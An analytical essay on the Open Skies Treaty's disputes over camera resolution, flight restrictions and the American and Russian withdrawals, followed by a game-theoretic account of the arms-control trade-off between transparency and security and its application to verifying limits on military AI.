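The treaty's 30-centimetre limit applied to both film and digital cameras, so going digital did not entitle Russia to sharper pictures. Stewart's comparison with Polaroids is therefore misleading about sharpness. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2016 that officials at the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered the Russian sensors to be within the treaty's scope and to add no capability beyond replacing film.

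Stewart had a stronger case on quantity and processing. A digital camera can take many more pictures on one flight than a film camera, and analysts do not have to scan them. A computer can line up this year's picture of a port with last year's and mark the changes much faster than a person can with two negatives.

A stronger version of the complaint was that Russia might process the images to get round the resolution limit. After a hearing in March 2016, Congressman Mike Coffman asked two senior officers in writing whether the new sensors were a significant concern for American nuclear forces. The Federation of American Scientists published their replies. General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's bombers and land-based nuclear missiles, answered that Russia could potentially keep the raw image data and later enhance it to show more detail than the treaty allowed. Vice Admiral Terry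 Benedict, who ran the Navy's submarine missile programmes, did not consider the sensors a significant concern. He thought the pictures were similar to commercial satellite imagery and added "only incremental value" to Russia's other sources.

Rand's scenario is technically possible, since software can recover extra detail from overlapping pictures, and the treaty's safeguards would not prevent it. *The Importance of the Open Skies Treaty* (Woolf, 2019), testimony to Congress by a specialist in nuclear weapons policy, explains that crews had to download the pictures with certified equipment so that nobody could alter them. An analyst in Moscow could still sharpen the original.

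Rand did not say, though, how much extra detail Russia might recover. The United States was entitled to a copy of the photographs Russia took over American territory, so if the copy included all the data, American analysts could have tried the same techniques and measured the gain. A large gain would have been a good argument for tightening the certification rules.

The two officers may also have had different forces in mind. Rand was responsible for fixed silos and airfields, while many of Benedict's missiles were at sea. But silos are an odd thing to worry about, because their positions had been known for decades and a sharper picture of a silo lid would hardly have helped Russia aim at it.

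Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, a think tank, asked why a commercially available camera flown within the agreed limits should put the United States at a disadvantage. In Arms Control Wonk's *In Defense of the Open Skies Treaty* (2016), he blames the Pentagon for being slow. It was directed to fit digital cameras in 2012 but did not ask companies for proposals until 2015, although the upgrade would cost perhaps $45 million. Krepon wanted to equip the American aircraft equally well, which would have dealt with the complaint that Russia had better cameras. It would not have met Stewart's objection. He acknowledged that both countries could use the same techniques but still wanted to deny them to Russia, and better American pictures of Russian bases would not have made Russian pictures of American ports less useful.

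The treaty permitted infrared and radar sensors, which also worried members of Congress. By January 2020, however, only photographic sensors had been certified for use, according to *Stay in the Open Skies Treaty…For Now*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

### Whether Russia could already see as much from space

When the US Senate considered the treaty in 1992, officials and outside experts broadly agreed that neither the United States nor Russia would learn much from the flights, because both had capable reconnaissance satellites. Woolf recalls that senators worried instead that members without satellites would see American installations for the first time, and that their copies of the photographs might leak to governments or groups outside the treaty.

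Haney told the House hearing in 2016 that Russia had a "lack of overhead capability", meaning satellites, so the flights let it reconnoitre parts of the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020) reports the same concern among other military and intelligence officials. The 1992 view and Haney's could each have been right at the time, since satellites wear out and have to be replaced. Although Haney gave no details, his remark deserves some weight because he had access to secret assessments of Russian satellites.

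A Russian shortage of satellites would matter less if Russia could buy satellite pictures. Commercial satellite pictures were probably about as sharp as Open Skies photographs. Krepon wrote in 2016 that anybody could buy satellite imagery with a resolution of 25 centimetres, compared with 30 under the treaty, but satellite companies usually quote pixel size, which is smaller than the resolution that the treaty's test with painted bars would measure. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, judged that satellites could often provide imagery of comparable or better quality.

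Critics of the treaty, including Royce, Nunes and Thornberry, also suggested that commercial satellite imagery could replace the flights. In May 2020 Marshall Billingslea, President Trump's envoy for arms control, said that anyone could download such imagery in seconds and that it met the treaty's original purpose. *Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports the counterargument that if commercial pictures are as good as the treaty's, Russia did not need the flights to photograph American infrastructure.

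This contradiction could disappear if commercial pictures were good enough to show that no army was gathering on a border but not good enough for planning a precise strike. To argue this, the administration would have had to explain what the aircraft recorded that the satellites missed, but its officials did not do so in public.

Aircraft do have some advantages over satellites. Russia's Foreign Ministry pointed out that they can look under the clouds, and that sending an aircraft is cheaper and easier than changing a satellite's orbit. An aircraft's crew can also choose when to fly, while a satellite's orbit determines when it passes over a place. The crew can pick a clear morning, or a time when the sun is low and long shadows make heights easier to judge. But under the treaty's rules, a crew could fly below the clouds to take photographs only if the clouds were above the camera's minimum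 height. It also had to give several days' notice of its visit, and the forecast might change in that time.

A former senior American official told Reif and Bugos that the United States and its allies had also used the flights to track long, winding infrastructure that is hard to photograph in a single satellite pass. Their pictures of Russian railway lines helped them understand how Russia might move military equipment, including nuclear warheads. The official added that the United States had used the flights to photograph the nuclear test site at Novaya Zemlya and to preview places it would later inspect under other treaties.

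This is the best public evidence that the pictures had intelligence value, though it concerns American flights. The United States had excellent satellites and still found the pictures worth having. Russia, with poorer satellites, probably gained at least as much from each flight, though it made fewer of them. It also had nobody to share with, because NATO members did not fly over one another and so had no pictures of the United States to sell it. Benedict's word "incremental" therefore seems about right, as long as it doesn't mean worthless. Haney's "critical component" may also have been right, but the evidence for it is not public.

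Brookings doubted that Russia gained more than the United States did, because the United States is the more open society and the flights revealed less new information about it. This is a good argument about the balance of benefits, but Stewart could have accepted it and still regretted what Russia was learning.

American officials could at least watch Russia collect its pictures. They flew on board, knew the route and were entitled to copies, although the State Department complained in 2015 that Russia had not supplied first-generation copies of its film. In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Russia Uses Open Skies Treaty to Identify Bombing Targets, U.S. Tells NATO* (2020), Alexandra Bell, a State Department adviser under Obama, says the flights gave the United States some idea of how Russia was monitoring American infrastructure, which it would lose if Russia relied on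 satellites instead. If Russian crews kept returning to the same group of power stations, for instance, American officials would know which ones to protect.

### From lawful pictures to a list of targets

Russian crews certainly photographed military bases. WIRED's *Trump Takes Aim at a Critical Cold War Treaty With Russia* (2019) describes a Tu-154M that spent four days in April 2019 flying over some of the most sensitive bases in the United States, including Area 51 in Nevada. Commanders had time to put things under cover before the aircraft arrived, but nobody can hide a port or an electricity substation.

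The treaty's cameras were well suited to photographing infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service writes that they could monitor factories, airports, roads and railways but could not capture sensitive details of items such as electronic equipment. An attacker who wants to disable a power station for a long time needs to know where it is, which parts are hardest to replace and exactly where those parts are. A map shows the station's location. A photograph with a resolution of 30 centimetres helps to identify and locate the parts, because large transformers are several metres long and stand in the open. It would show little about the control system inside the building.

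Russia flew over the United States only five or six times a year, by its own count. That is far too seldom to learn an airbase's daily routine, but enough to keep records of infrastructure up to date, because a refinery or harbour may look much the same for years. The worry that lawful photographs could together yield useful intelligence is therefore more persuasive for civilian infrastructure than for military activity, which the treaty's negotiators had mainly wanted members to see.

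It is much easier to show that Russia could have made such a file than to show that it did. When Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced on 21 May 2020 that the United States would leave the treaty, he said that Moscow "appears" to use the pictures to support a new doctrine of attacking critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe with precision conventional weapons. Defense One (2020) also quotes him as calling the treaty a tool for "military coercion", and The Washington Times (2020) quotes his claim that Russia had "weaponized" it. The newspaper went further than Pompeo's "appears", reporting as fact that Russia was using the pictures to plan cruise missile strikes.

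Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said the same day that he was "not at liberty" to give some of the details behind the concern. Two Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Ted Cruz, had already introduced a bill to declassify as much intelligence as possible on how Russia exploited the treaty, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Jimmy Panetta. Both opposed the treaty and evidently expected the material to help their case. Their bill also suggests that the most important evidence was still secret.

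Neither Pompeo nor Ford offered good evidence, such as a Russian target file containing a treaty photograph or testimony from somebody who had prepared one. Intelligence agencies may have had such evidence and kept it secret to protect a source, or they may have inferred Russia's purpose from its choice of routes. Routes are weak evidence, because a crew gathering pictures for a general archive might fly over the same ports and railways.

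Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power grid since 2022 make the doctrine that Pompeo described more believable, because Russia has repeatedly used precise long-range weapons against civilian infrastructure. But the attacks don't show whether the planners used Open Skies photographs. Soviet engineers had designed much of the Ukrainian grid, so Russia had other ways of knowing its layout.

Russia's Foreign Ministry evaded the charge. It said the United States had insisted on opening each member's whole territory to the flights, and that American crews over Russia filmed "not only parks and beaches" but civilian infrastructure. The former official's account of the railway pictures supports the claim about infrastructure. The ministry maintained that Russia had always kept to the treaty but did not say what Russia did with its photographs.

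### Why this was a different complaint from the one about Iraq

The American officials who criticised the Russian flights objected to pictures that Russia took openly, with approved cameras and with Americans on board. Ford conceded that this was "not a violation per se", though he called it deeply corrosive to trust. The officials did not claim to have found anything hidden on the aircraft, whereas in Iraq US intelligence reportedly hid antennas in equipment that the inspectors believed was for their cameras.

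His concession is surprising because the treaty required members to use the pictures only for the treaty's purposes, which did not include planning a missile strike on a power station. If Washington had proof of such planning, it could have accused Russia of breaking that rule. It may have been unwilling to reveal the proof, had only suspicions, or thought the treaty's purposes were too broad to support an accusation.

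Bell said that the treaty "was not designed" to deal with how long members kept the data or how they secured it, and that diplomats should have worked this out. New rules would have been difficult to enforce. If the members had agreed to delete their pictures after five years, for example, an inspector could not have made sure that Russia had kept no copies.

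## Flight restrictions, data sharing and the two withdrawals

The formal American charges against Russia were about access. The treaty gave visitors the right to observe any point in the host's territory, and the United States accused Russia of breaking this rule over Kaliningrad, along the border with Georgia and, in 2019, around a military exercise. Russia denied every violation and had its own complaints against Georgia and the United States.

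### The 500-kilometre limit over Kaliningrad

Kaliningrad is a small, heavily militarised piece of Russia on the Baltic coast, between Poland and Lithuania. In 2014 Russia declared that observation flights could cover no more than 500 kilometres over it. The overall limit for flights from Kubinka was by then 5,500 kilometres, more than enough to photograph all of Kaliningrad.

Russia blamed a 2014 Polish flight. In a May 2020 paper quoted by Reif and Bugos, its Foreign Ministry said the Polish crew had flown "back and forth" over the region and disrupted its only international airport at serious cost. According to Davis in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, Russia also claimed that the flight had endangered civilian aircraft. The treaty gives these arguments little support. It banned circling and crossing the same point twice, but a crew could fly as many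 parallel lines as its total distance allowed, and observation flights took priority over ordinary air traffic. The United States argued that the treaty did not let a host set a smaller limit for one region, and that the members had already ruled out shortening the permitted distances.

The limit had a modest practical effect. The Heritage Foundation (2020), while listing Russia's violations, acknowledged that it did not put any single point off limits. A crew could choose which 500 kilometres to fly, but might need another flight from its quota to see the rest. Russia claimed that visitors could still photograph between 77 and 98% of the region. This is plausible because Kaliningrad is only about 200 kilometres long and the permitted cameras could capture ground up to 50 kilometres to each side, though less sharply at a distance.

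The Foreign Ministry contrasted this with the 2.7% of Alaska that it said a Russian crew could observe. The comparison is misleading because Alaska is roughly a hundred times as large as Kaliningrad, so 2.7% of Alaska is more than twice Kaliningrad's entire area.

In February 2020 Russia let a team from Estonia, Lithuania and the United States fly 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad. James Gilmore, the American ambassador to the OSCE, called the flight "very cooperative", but Christopher Ford of the State Department said Russia treated its legal obligations as guidelines. Davis suspects that Moscow may have timed the flight to influence the American debate about leaving the treaty. The flight was an exception. The US compliance report described in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* found that Russia had made clear in 2020 that its policy had not changed.

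### The border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia

After its war with Georgia in August 2008, Russia recognised two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states, but very few other governments did. The treaty forbade flights within ten kilometres of the border with a state that had not joined, presumably to keep aircraft from straying over countries that had not agreed to the flights. In May 2010 Russia began applying this rule along its borders with the two regions, on the grounds that neither was a member. The United States and other members replied that the rule did not apply because both regions belonged to Georgia, which was a member.

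Russia's reading follows from its recognition of the two regions, so other members could not accept the closed strip without seeming to accept the recognition as well. The Russian Foreign Ministry said crews could photograph the strip reliably without flying over it, which is probably true given the cameras' range. If so, the ban hid very little, and its main value to Russia was diplomatic.

Georgia responded in 2012 by refusing all Russian flights over its territory and suspending its own flights over Russia. Moscow called this a violation. The complaint had some force, because the treaty obliged every member to accept flights, even if it had a grievance against the country making them. In April 2018 Russia offered to reopen the strip permanently if Georgia let Russian crews back in. Georgia did not, and a year later Russia rejected a route that an American, Swedish and German team had planned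 through the strip. Washington took the rejection as proof that Russia was still violating the treaty, though Russia had never promised to reopen the strip unconditionally.

Russia used the treaty in a similar way after it annexed Crimea in 2014. *Turbulence in arms control* (Lavikainen, 2020) explains that Russia designated a refuelling airfield there so that a Western crew that landed could seem to recognise Crimea as Russian. The U.S. Department of Defense later cited such "propaganda narratives" among its reasons for leaving the treaty. Neither the Crimean airfield nor the Georgian strip had much to do with protecting military secrets.

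### The halt to flights in 2018

Each autumn the members had to agree who would fly over whom in the following year. For 2018 Russia asked for a flight over Georgia, and Georgia refused to support any plan that included one, according to BITS. Because the members decided by consensus, Georgia's refusal blocked the plan for everyone. The treaty let a state keep its previous year's allocation if the members could not agree on a new one within three weeks. This rule should have kept many flights going, but the members made no regular flights in 2018.

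The Congressional Research Service (2020) instead writes that the United States delayed the year's flights by blocking approval of new Russian cameras, and that flights resumed after Washington reversed this decision in late 2018. Georgia's refusal was probably the main cause, because a dispute over Russian cameras does not explain why Swedish or French aircraft also stayed on the ground, though the American objection certainly contributed. The members agreed on a slightly changed plan on 22 October 2018, and in February 2019 the United States made its first regular flight over Russia since 2017.

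*U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*, in Arms Control Today, quotes a complaint from the time of the halt that the United States could "live without that data" but 32 other countries lacked the same alternatives. It also reports a State Department official's testimony that Russia had recently resolved one of its violations. Negotiation was therefore still producing some results less than two years before the United States gave notice of withdrawal.

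### American restrictions and the exercise of 2019

The United States had meanwhile restricted Russian flights. On 26 September 2017 it told the members in Vienna that it would shorten the permitted flight distance over Hawaii, stop waiving certain aviation safety rules and no longer let Russian crews stay overnight at some refuelling airfields. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser, citing The Wall Street Journal, gave the new limit over Hawaii, where the US Pacific Fleet is based, as 900 kilometres, about half the earlier distance. Reif and Bugos add that the United States restricted flights over Fort Greely in Alaska, where it keeps missiles for shooting down incoming warheads. They date the American measures to 2016, but the announcement in Vienna makes 2017 more likely.

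The United States presented these steps as a response to the Kaliningrad limit. The Moscow Times (2017) reported that Russia retaliated by cutting the number of its airbases open to American observation aircraft from 1 January 2018. The pressure did not change Russian policy. It also slightly weakened the American case, because the distance limit over Hawaii closely resembled the Kaliningrad limit that the United States had condemned.

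Russia's refusal of a flight in September 2019 was more serious. An American and Canadian team had planned a route over Orenburg, where Russia was holding its large annual exercise, called Tsentr that year. By the American account, Russian officials signed the plan on 17 September without mentioning any closed airspace near the exercise. Two days later they refused to let the aircraft take off for that part of the route, and produced a notice closing the airspace within 150 kilometres of Orenburg's airfield. The notice still allowed aircraft above 27,000 feet, but when the team offered to fly at 37,000 feet, Russia refused again.

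Russia said it could not guarantee the aircraft's safety and offered a later time, by which the exercise in the area would have finished. The Americans rejected the offer. The treaty let a host propose another time for a flight through dangerous airspace only while the two sides were planning the route, and Russia had already signed the plan. The refusal affected one flight, whereas the other restrictions lasted for years. But it was the clearest breach of the treaty's purpose, because the negotiators had wanted members to see large troop movements.

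### The American withdrawal

The United States gave formal notice on 22 May 2020, the day after Pompeo announced the withdrawal, and its membership ended six months later, on 22 November. Davis points out that this timing ensured that the country would leave before the winner of the November election took office. He adds that the Trump administration ignored conditions for withdrawal that Congress had written into law in December 2019.

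Pompeo said Washington might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance, and President Trump saw "a very good chance" of a new agreement, but neither happened. Foreign ministries and other officials from all 34 members discussed the consequences by video on 6 July, according to OSCE's *Conference of States Parties to the Open Skies Treaty discusses U.S. intent* (2020), but announced no result.

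The allies accepted the American charges against Russia more readily than the decision to withdraw. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, blamed Russia's flight restrictions for undermining the treaty. Twelve European governments, ten of them in NATO, said they shared the concerns about Russia but regretted the American decision and would carry on with the treaty. None of the treaty's other members thought the violations serious enough to endanger it.

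The complaints predated the Trump administration. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Broken Treaties, Closing Skies* recounts that in June 2015 the Obama administration was objecting to the restrictions over Kaliningrad and saying that American crews had been unable to fly near the border between Russia and Ukraine since an airliner was shot down there the year before. But the State Department's public reports did not formally declare Russia in violation until 2018, in the first report that Trump's officials had drafted in full. By then the Kaliningrad limit had been in place for about four years, and the Georgian strip had been closed for almost eight.

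Four Democratic senators argued that diplomacy could settle these disputes, as it had when Russia restricted flights over Chechnya. Pompeo's other main charge, that Russia used the photographs to choose targets, rested on evidence that the US government kept secret.

The age of the aircraft is a weaker explanation for the American withdrawal. The United States had two OC-135Bs for Open Skies flights, and in May 2018 a House committee blocked a plan to replace them. The cost of replacing them gave opponents of the treaty another argument, but the government had budgeted for two new aircraft before the withdrawal, and the Air Force cancelled that programme only afterwards.

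Lavikainen also points to a belief among influential Republicans that treaties restricting the United States harm its interests. Trump had already left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in 2019. This belief helps explain why the administration withdrew from Open Skies when it did, against its allies' advice and without meeting Congress's conditions.

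Joe Biden condemned the withdrawal as a candidate but decided as president not to reverse it, which hostility to treaties does not explain. His State Department told allies in March 2021 that rejoining a treaty "that Russia continues to violate" would send the wrong message. He would probably also have needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate, which he lacked. Still, Russia's violations probably mattered more than Trump's critics allowed. Previous administrations had stayed in the treaty despite them, but once the United States had left, the violations made it hard to return.

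### Russia's demand for written assurances

The American exit put Russia at a disadvantage. Russian crews could no longer fly over the United States, while America's allies could still fly over Russia and might share their images with Washington. On 12 November 2020 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, asked the remaining members for legally binding promises not to pass data from flights over Russia to the United States and not to close any part of their territory to Russian flights, including areas with American bases. He accused Washington of pressing its allies to pass on the data and close territory to Russian flights. The other members rejected the accusation.

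Graef, in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, traces the steps that followed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 December 2020 | Russia submits a draft decision on data security and access, for discussion in Vienna on 25 January |
| 17 December 2020 | President Putin says Russia cannot let NATO members fly over it and make everything available to the Americans |
| 22 December 2020 | Russia demands binding acceptance of its draft by 1 January |
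| 30 December 2020 | Sixteen European members refuse but offer further talks |
| 15 January 2021 | Russia announces that it will begin the procedure for leaving |
| 19 May 2021 | The lower house of the Russian parliament votes unanimously to leave |
| 27 May 2021 | The United States tells Russia that it will not rejoin |
| 7 June 2021 | Putin signs the withdrawal law |
| 18 June 2021 | Russia gives formal notice |
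| 18 December 2021 | Russia's membership ends |

The treaty already covered most of what Russia asked for. Members could observe any point, including American bases, and the rules provided for sharing photographs among members, though they did not expressly mention former members. Carnegie Endowment's *Is There a Future for Open Skies Without Russia?* (2021) argues that written promises would therefore have added nothing, and that Washington would have learned little from the photographs because it had its own satellites.

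Russia still had grounds for concern, because the United States and its allies routinely share intelligence and Russia could not have detected a German or Polish official handing a file to an American colleague. But a second promise would have been no easier to check than the first. If the United States had closed a base to flights, by contrast, a Russian crew would have noticed at once and could have complained publicly.

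The way Russia pressed its demand suggests that it did not much expect agreement. Its note of 22 December gave governments ten days, over Christmas, to accept a binding commitment, although the members were due to discuss the subject a month later. The Carnegie Endowment concludes that Moscow cared less about security than about equal status with Washington, and welcomed the chance to divide the NATO allies. Carnegie also blames the European members and Canada for not taking Russia's concerns seriously and for waiting to see whether Biden would rejoin the treaty or Moscow would back down.

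After January, Russian officials said they might reconsider if the United States gave a clear sign that it would return, but they insisted they would not accept a special procedure to make its return easier. This supports the view that Russia mainly wanted equal treatment, but it is also consistent with a real worry about data. If the United States had rejoined, it would have been entitled to the photographs anyway, and Russia could have photographed American territory in exchange. Russia would not accept being watched by the whole alliance while Russian aircraft could not fly over the alliance's leading member.

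Russia's parliament voted before Washington gave its answer. Two weeks after that answer, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov declared Russia's part in the treaty "closed forever" (Rammer, 2021, *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty*).

The American withdrawal did more than any of the other disputes to end the treaty's usefulness. Georgia's quarrel with Russia had stopped every regular flight for a year, but the members settled the allocations and resumed flying. They had also put up with the Kaliningrad limit since 2014. Russia made its demand about data only because the United States had left, and it might well have stayed if the United States had.

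### What Europe lost

Almost a third of the more than 1,500 flights under the treaty had gone over Russia and Belarus. The United States could replace most of what it lost with satellites, but many European members could not. Graef and his colleague Moritz Kütt, quoted by The Moscow Times (2021), had warned that the American exit alone would be an important loss for NATO allies without reconnaissance satellites. They also valued the contact between the two sides on board the planes.

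Open Skies photographs were useful partly because governments could show them to each other. During the first phase of the war in Ukraine, which began in 2014, members made 22 flights over Russian territory to watch its forces. In December 2018, after Russia had seized Ukrainian sailors, the United States flew over Ukraine outside the normal quotas to show support. Governments keep their best satellite pictures secret to hide what the satellites can do, so Lavikainen doubts that these could usually serve the same purpose.

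The United States told its allies that it was looking for ways to give them more imagery. Pranay Vaddi, a former State Department official quoted by Reif and Bugos, warned that declassifying images takes time and that opponents would dismiss commercial ones as doctored. An Open Skies photograph was harder to dismiss because the country photographed had its own copy.

Even so, the loss was smaller than it might seem. Russia's exit took effect about ten weeks before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but flights over Russia had already become impractical in late 2020, when Moscow imposed strict Covid quarantine rules on visiting teams. Before the invasion, commercial satellite companies published pictures of the Russian build-up, and the United States made unusually detailed intelligence public. So smaller states had evidence of the danger, although they depended on others for it. Sweden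 and Finland, which were not yet in NATO, lost a source that did not depend on American goodwill.

### The treaty in 2026

The treaty remains in force, and no state has left since Russia. The OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* lists 32 members and describes monthly meetings in Vienna. France and Britain said in July 2021 that they remained fully committed to it. In Arms Control Today's *Members Discuss Open Skies Treaty After Russia Withdraws*, the researcher Katarina Kertysova argues that flights over Ukraine, Georgia and Bosnia and Herzegovina still had value.

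Members now fly much less under the treaty. Most NATO members lost their main destination when Russia left, since they did not fly over one another. Canada had made more than half its flights over Russia and Belarus. At the end of 2021, only eight members had certified aircraft with sensors. One of them, Bulgaria, had stopped flying, and another, Sweden, had decided to stop leasing its aircraft to others.

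In March 2024 Britain hosted its first Open Skies activity since 2021, a training mission with a Romanian aircraft. According to Joint Forces News' *Joint NATO Open Skies Training Mission Over UK* (2024), the British team had photographed just over 200 kilometres of terrain in the previous year. Russia had allowed a single flight over Kaliningrad to cover more than twice that distance.

The treaty's members held their fifth review conference in Vienna in October 2025, chaired by Bosnia and Herzegovina. *Bosnia chairs 5th Review Conference in Vienna* (Karimkhanov, 2025) describes talks on improving procedures and technical standards. *MFA* (BelTA, 2025), a report by the Belarusian state news agency, quotes the Belarusian diplomat Vasily Pavlov as saying that the two withdrawals had cut the area open to observation by 80% and that some members might be thinking of leaving.

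Belarus has stayed in the treaty, but it used to fly jointly with Russia and has no observation aircraft, airfields equipped for the flights or trained staff of its own. Pavlov said that Belarus had asked Germany and Romania about hiring an aircraft, and that they replied that talks were impossible in the current political and military circumstances.

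## Why proof of compliance can expose other secrets

Iraq admitted inspectors to weapons plants but barred them from palaces, and American officials objected to photographs that Russia had taken lawfully. Both disputes were about collateral information. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers a theory of when this problem makes an agreement impossible.

Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. Two rivals that both agreed to arm less could save money without either gaining an advantage, yet such agreements are rare. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. A government can remove that fear by letting its rival look wherever it likes, but the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that governments refuse because of the transparency–security trade-off: monitoring close enough to prove compliance may also expose the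 monitored state to attack or competition.

### The model in words

State A monitors and state B may arm. In every period they divide something valuable, such as territory or influence. A either proposes a division or starts a conflict, which can mean an invasion, sanctions, support for a coup or an arms race. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept A's offer and whether to arm in secret. An attempt to arm costs money and may fail. If it succeeds, B becomes stronger and A has to offer it more from then on.

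In a deal, A makes generous offers as long as B does not arm. B can help A check this by admitting inspectors, allowing flights over its territory or reporting what it has. This openness raises τ, the chance that A will notice an attempt to arm. It also improves A's prospects in a conflict, because A learns where B's forces are, how good they are or who guards its leader.

A deal therefore has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that A is likely enough to catch B cheating that B would do better to comply. The security requirement is that A does not learn so much that it would do better to attack than to keep the deal.

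If openness gave A no advantage in a conflict, the two states could always reach a deal, however much B wanted the weapons, because B could keep opening up until A was satisfied. In the model, secrecy can also have an innocent reason. Without a deal, B refuses to open up even though A already knows that it is arming, because B wants to protect its other secrets.

### The two conditions in symbols

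The table simplifies Coe and Vaynman's notation and gives each symbol a value for an invented example. Each period is worth 1 in total. Later periods count for less, so the whole future is worth 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 in the example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight of the next period relative to the present one | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one attempt to arm succeeds | 0.2 |
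| k | Cost to B of one attempt | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded | varies |
| N | B's value from a conflict once it has armed | 8 |
| C | B's value if it is closed and there is no deal | 3 |
| F | A's value from a conflict while B is open | 5 + aτ |
| P | B's value if A catches it cheating and punishes it | 3 − aτ |
| S | What a deal saves: the total value minus F and P | 2 |

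Their Proposition 3 states that a deal with openness is possible only if both of these inequalities hold:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

1 + δF − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The upper inequality is the transparency requirement, which protects A. The right side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from new weapons minus the cost of trying to get them. The left side is what B risks losing if A finds out, either because the attempt succeeds and the weapons become obvious or because it fails and A detects it anyway.

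The lower inequality is the security requirement, which protects B. A could attack while B is open to inspection and get F. B could openly shut the inspectors out and begin to arm. A deal has to give each state at least as much as its alternative, so the two alternatives together can't be worth more than the total there is to share. The 1 at the start is the value of the current period, which the two states have already divided when B shuts the inspectors out. As A learns more, F rises, and eventually A wants so much that too little is left to keep B in the deal.

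### A worked example

Suppose that if B had stayed closed, a conflict would give A 5 and B 3 and destroy the other 2. Suppose also that A cannot detect B's arming from outside. According to a test in the appendix to Coe and Vaynman, the two states then end up in conflict without a deal. B could expect about 4.79 from arming in peace, and A would insist on at least 5. Together these exceed the 9.64 that would remain to share after B's attempts to arm used up the rest.

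A deal that left B closed would fail, because B would risk losing 0.36 by cheating and its temptation would be 0.8. B therefore has to open up. Let openness move an amount aτ of conflict value from B to A. The number a measures how much dangerous collateral information A gets along with each increase in detection. The two requirements become:

τ(1.44 − 0.18a) ≥ 0.44

aτ ≤ 1.11

| a | Lowest τ that satisfies A | Highest τ that is safe for B | Is a deal possible? |
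|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.35 | 1 | Yes |
| 2.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | Only just |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.37 | No |

If a is 1, any detection rate from about 0.35 to 1 allows a deal. If a is 3, A needs a rate of at least 0.49 but B can safely allow no more than 0.37, so they cannot agree. More thorough inspections would not help, because they would exceed B's limit by even more. Reducing a from 3 to 2.5 would make a deal possible without any improvement in detection.

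The lowest rate that satisfies A also rises with a. When A is better informed, it demands a larger share of the total, which leaves less to reward B for complying.

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured *a* for Iraq or for an AI laboratory, and the damage from openness may not grow linearly.

### Battleships and bombers between the wars

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on Iraq, the Cold War and the great powers' negotiations between the two world wars. The naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) limited large warships without providing for inspections. Inspections were unnecessary because battleships took years to build in yards that spies could watch.

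The same governments failed to limit aircraft and armies. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked compliance. Inspection was feasible, since Allied supervisors had monitored Germany's disarmament after 1919. But in 1932 the British Admiralty warned that inspectors might find out how far the country's stocks of war material had dwindled, which its political head called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain wanted to hide this weakness not only from its enemies but also from France, which might have stopped relying on Britain's promise to help defend it.

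### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, later asked why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. One of the two properties they named, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but a military drone may look just like a commercial one. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses are harder to tell apart.

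An inspection is more dangerous to the host when the technology is highly integrated, meaning that the armed forces and the economy use it widely. Inspectors who check drones might learn about many other weapons and products that use the same parts, while inspectors at a uranium enrichment plant learn little about a country's tanks or its car industry.

Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 military technologies on both properties. Some changed category over the years, which gave them 29 cases.

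| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Agreement is easiest. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States watch from outside or restrict inspectors. |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Agreement is hardest. |

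They call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". The only real agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or germ weapons. Daley says ordinary politics, including disputes over export controls, also kept governments from agreeing on inspections.

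Space technology shows how a dead zone can develop. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American analysts could usually tell what a Soviet one was for. By the late 1970s satellites had many uses. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet Union wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can meet a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The United States refused but struggled to find a way to prove the shuttle harmless. American officials also feared that inspectors would learn too much about their other satellites. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

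### Why AI may be in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe apply the argument to AI in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). The same model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or for an army, and civilian and military organisations are both adopting AI throughout their work. To check a limit on military AI, inspectors would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the system. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the IAEA.

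They suggest an "AI cartel" instead, in which the leading states and companies would agree to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for instance by running the two on separate hardware. Governments have created such differences before, sometimes without meaning to. In the 1960s American and Soviet nuclear missiles stood on launch pads much like those of space rockets. Both countries then moved the missiles to underground silos to protect them from attack, which also made them easy to recognise.

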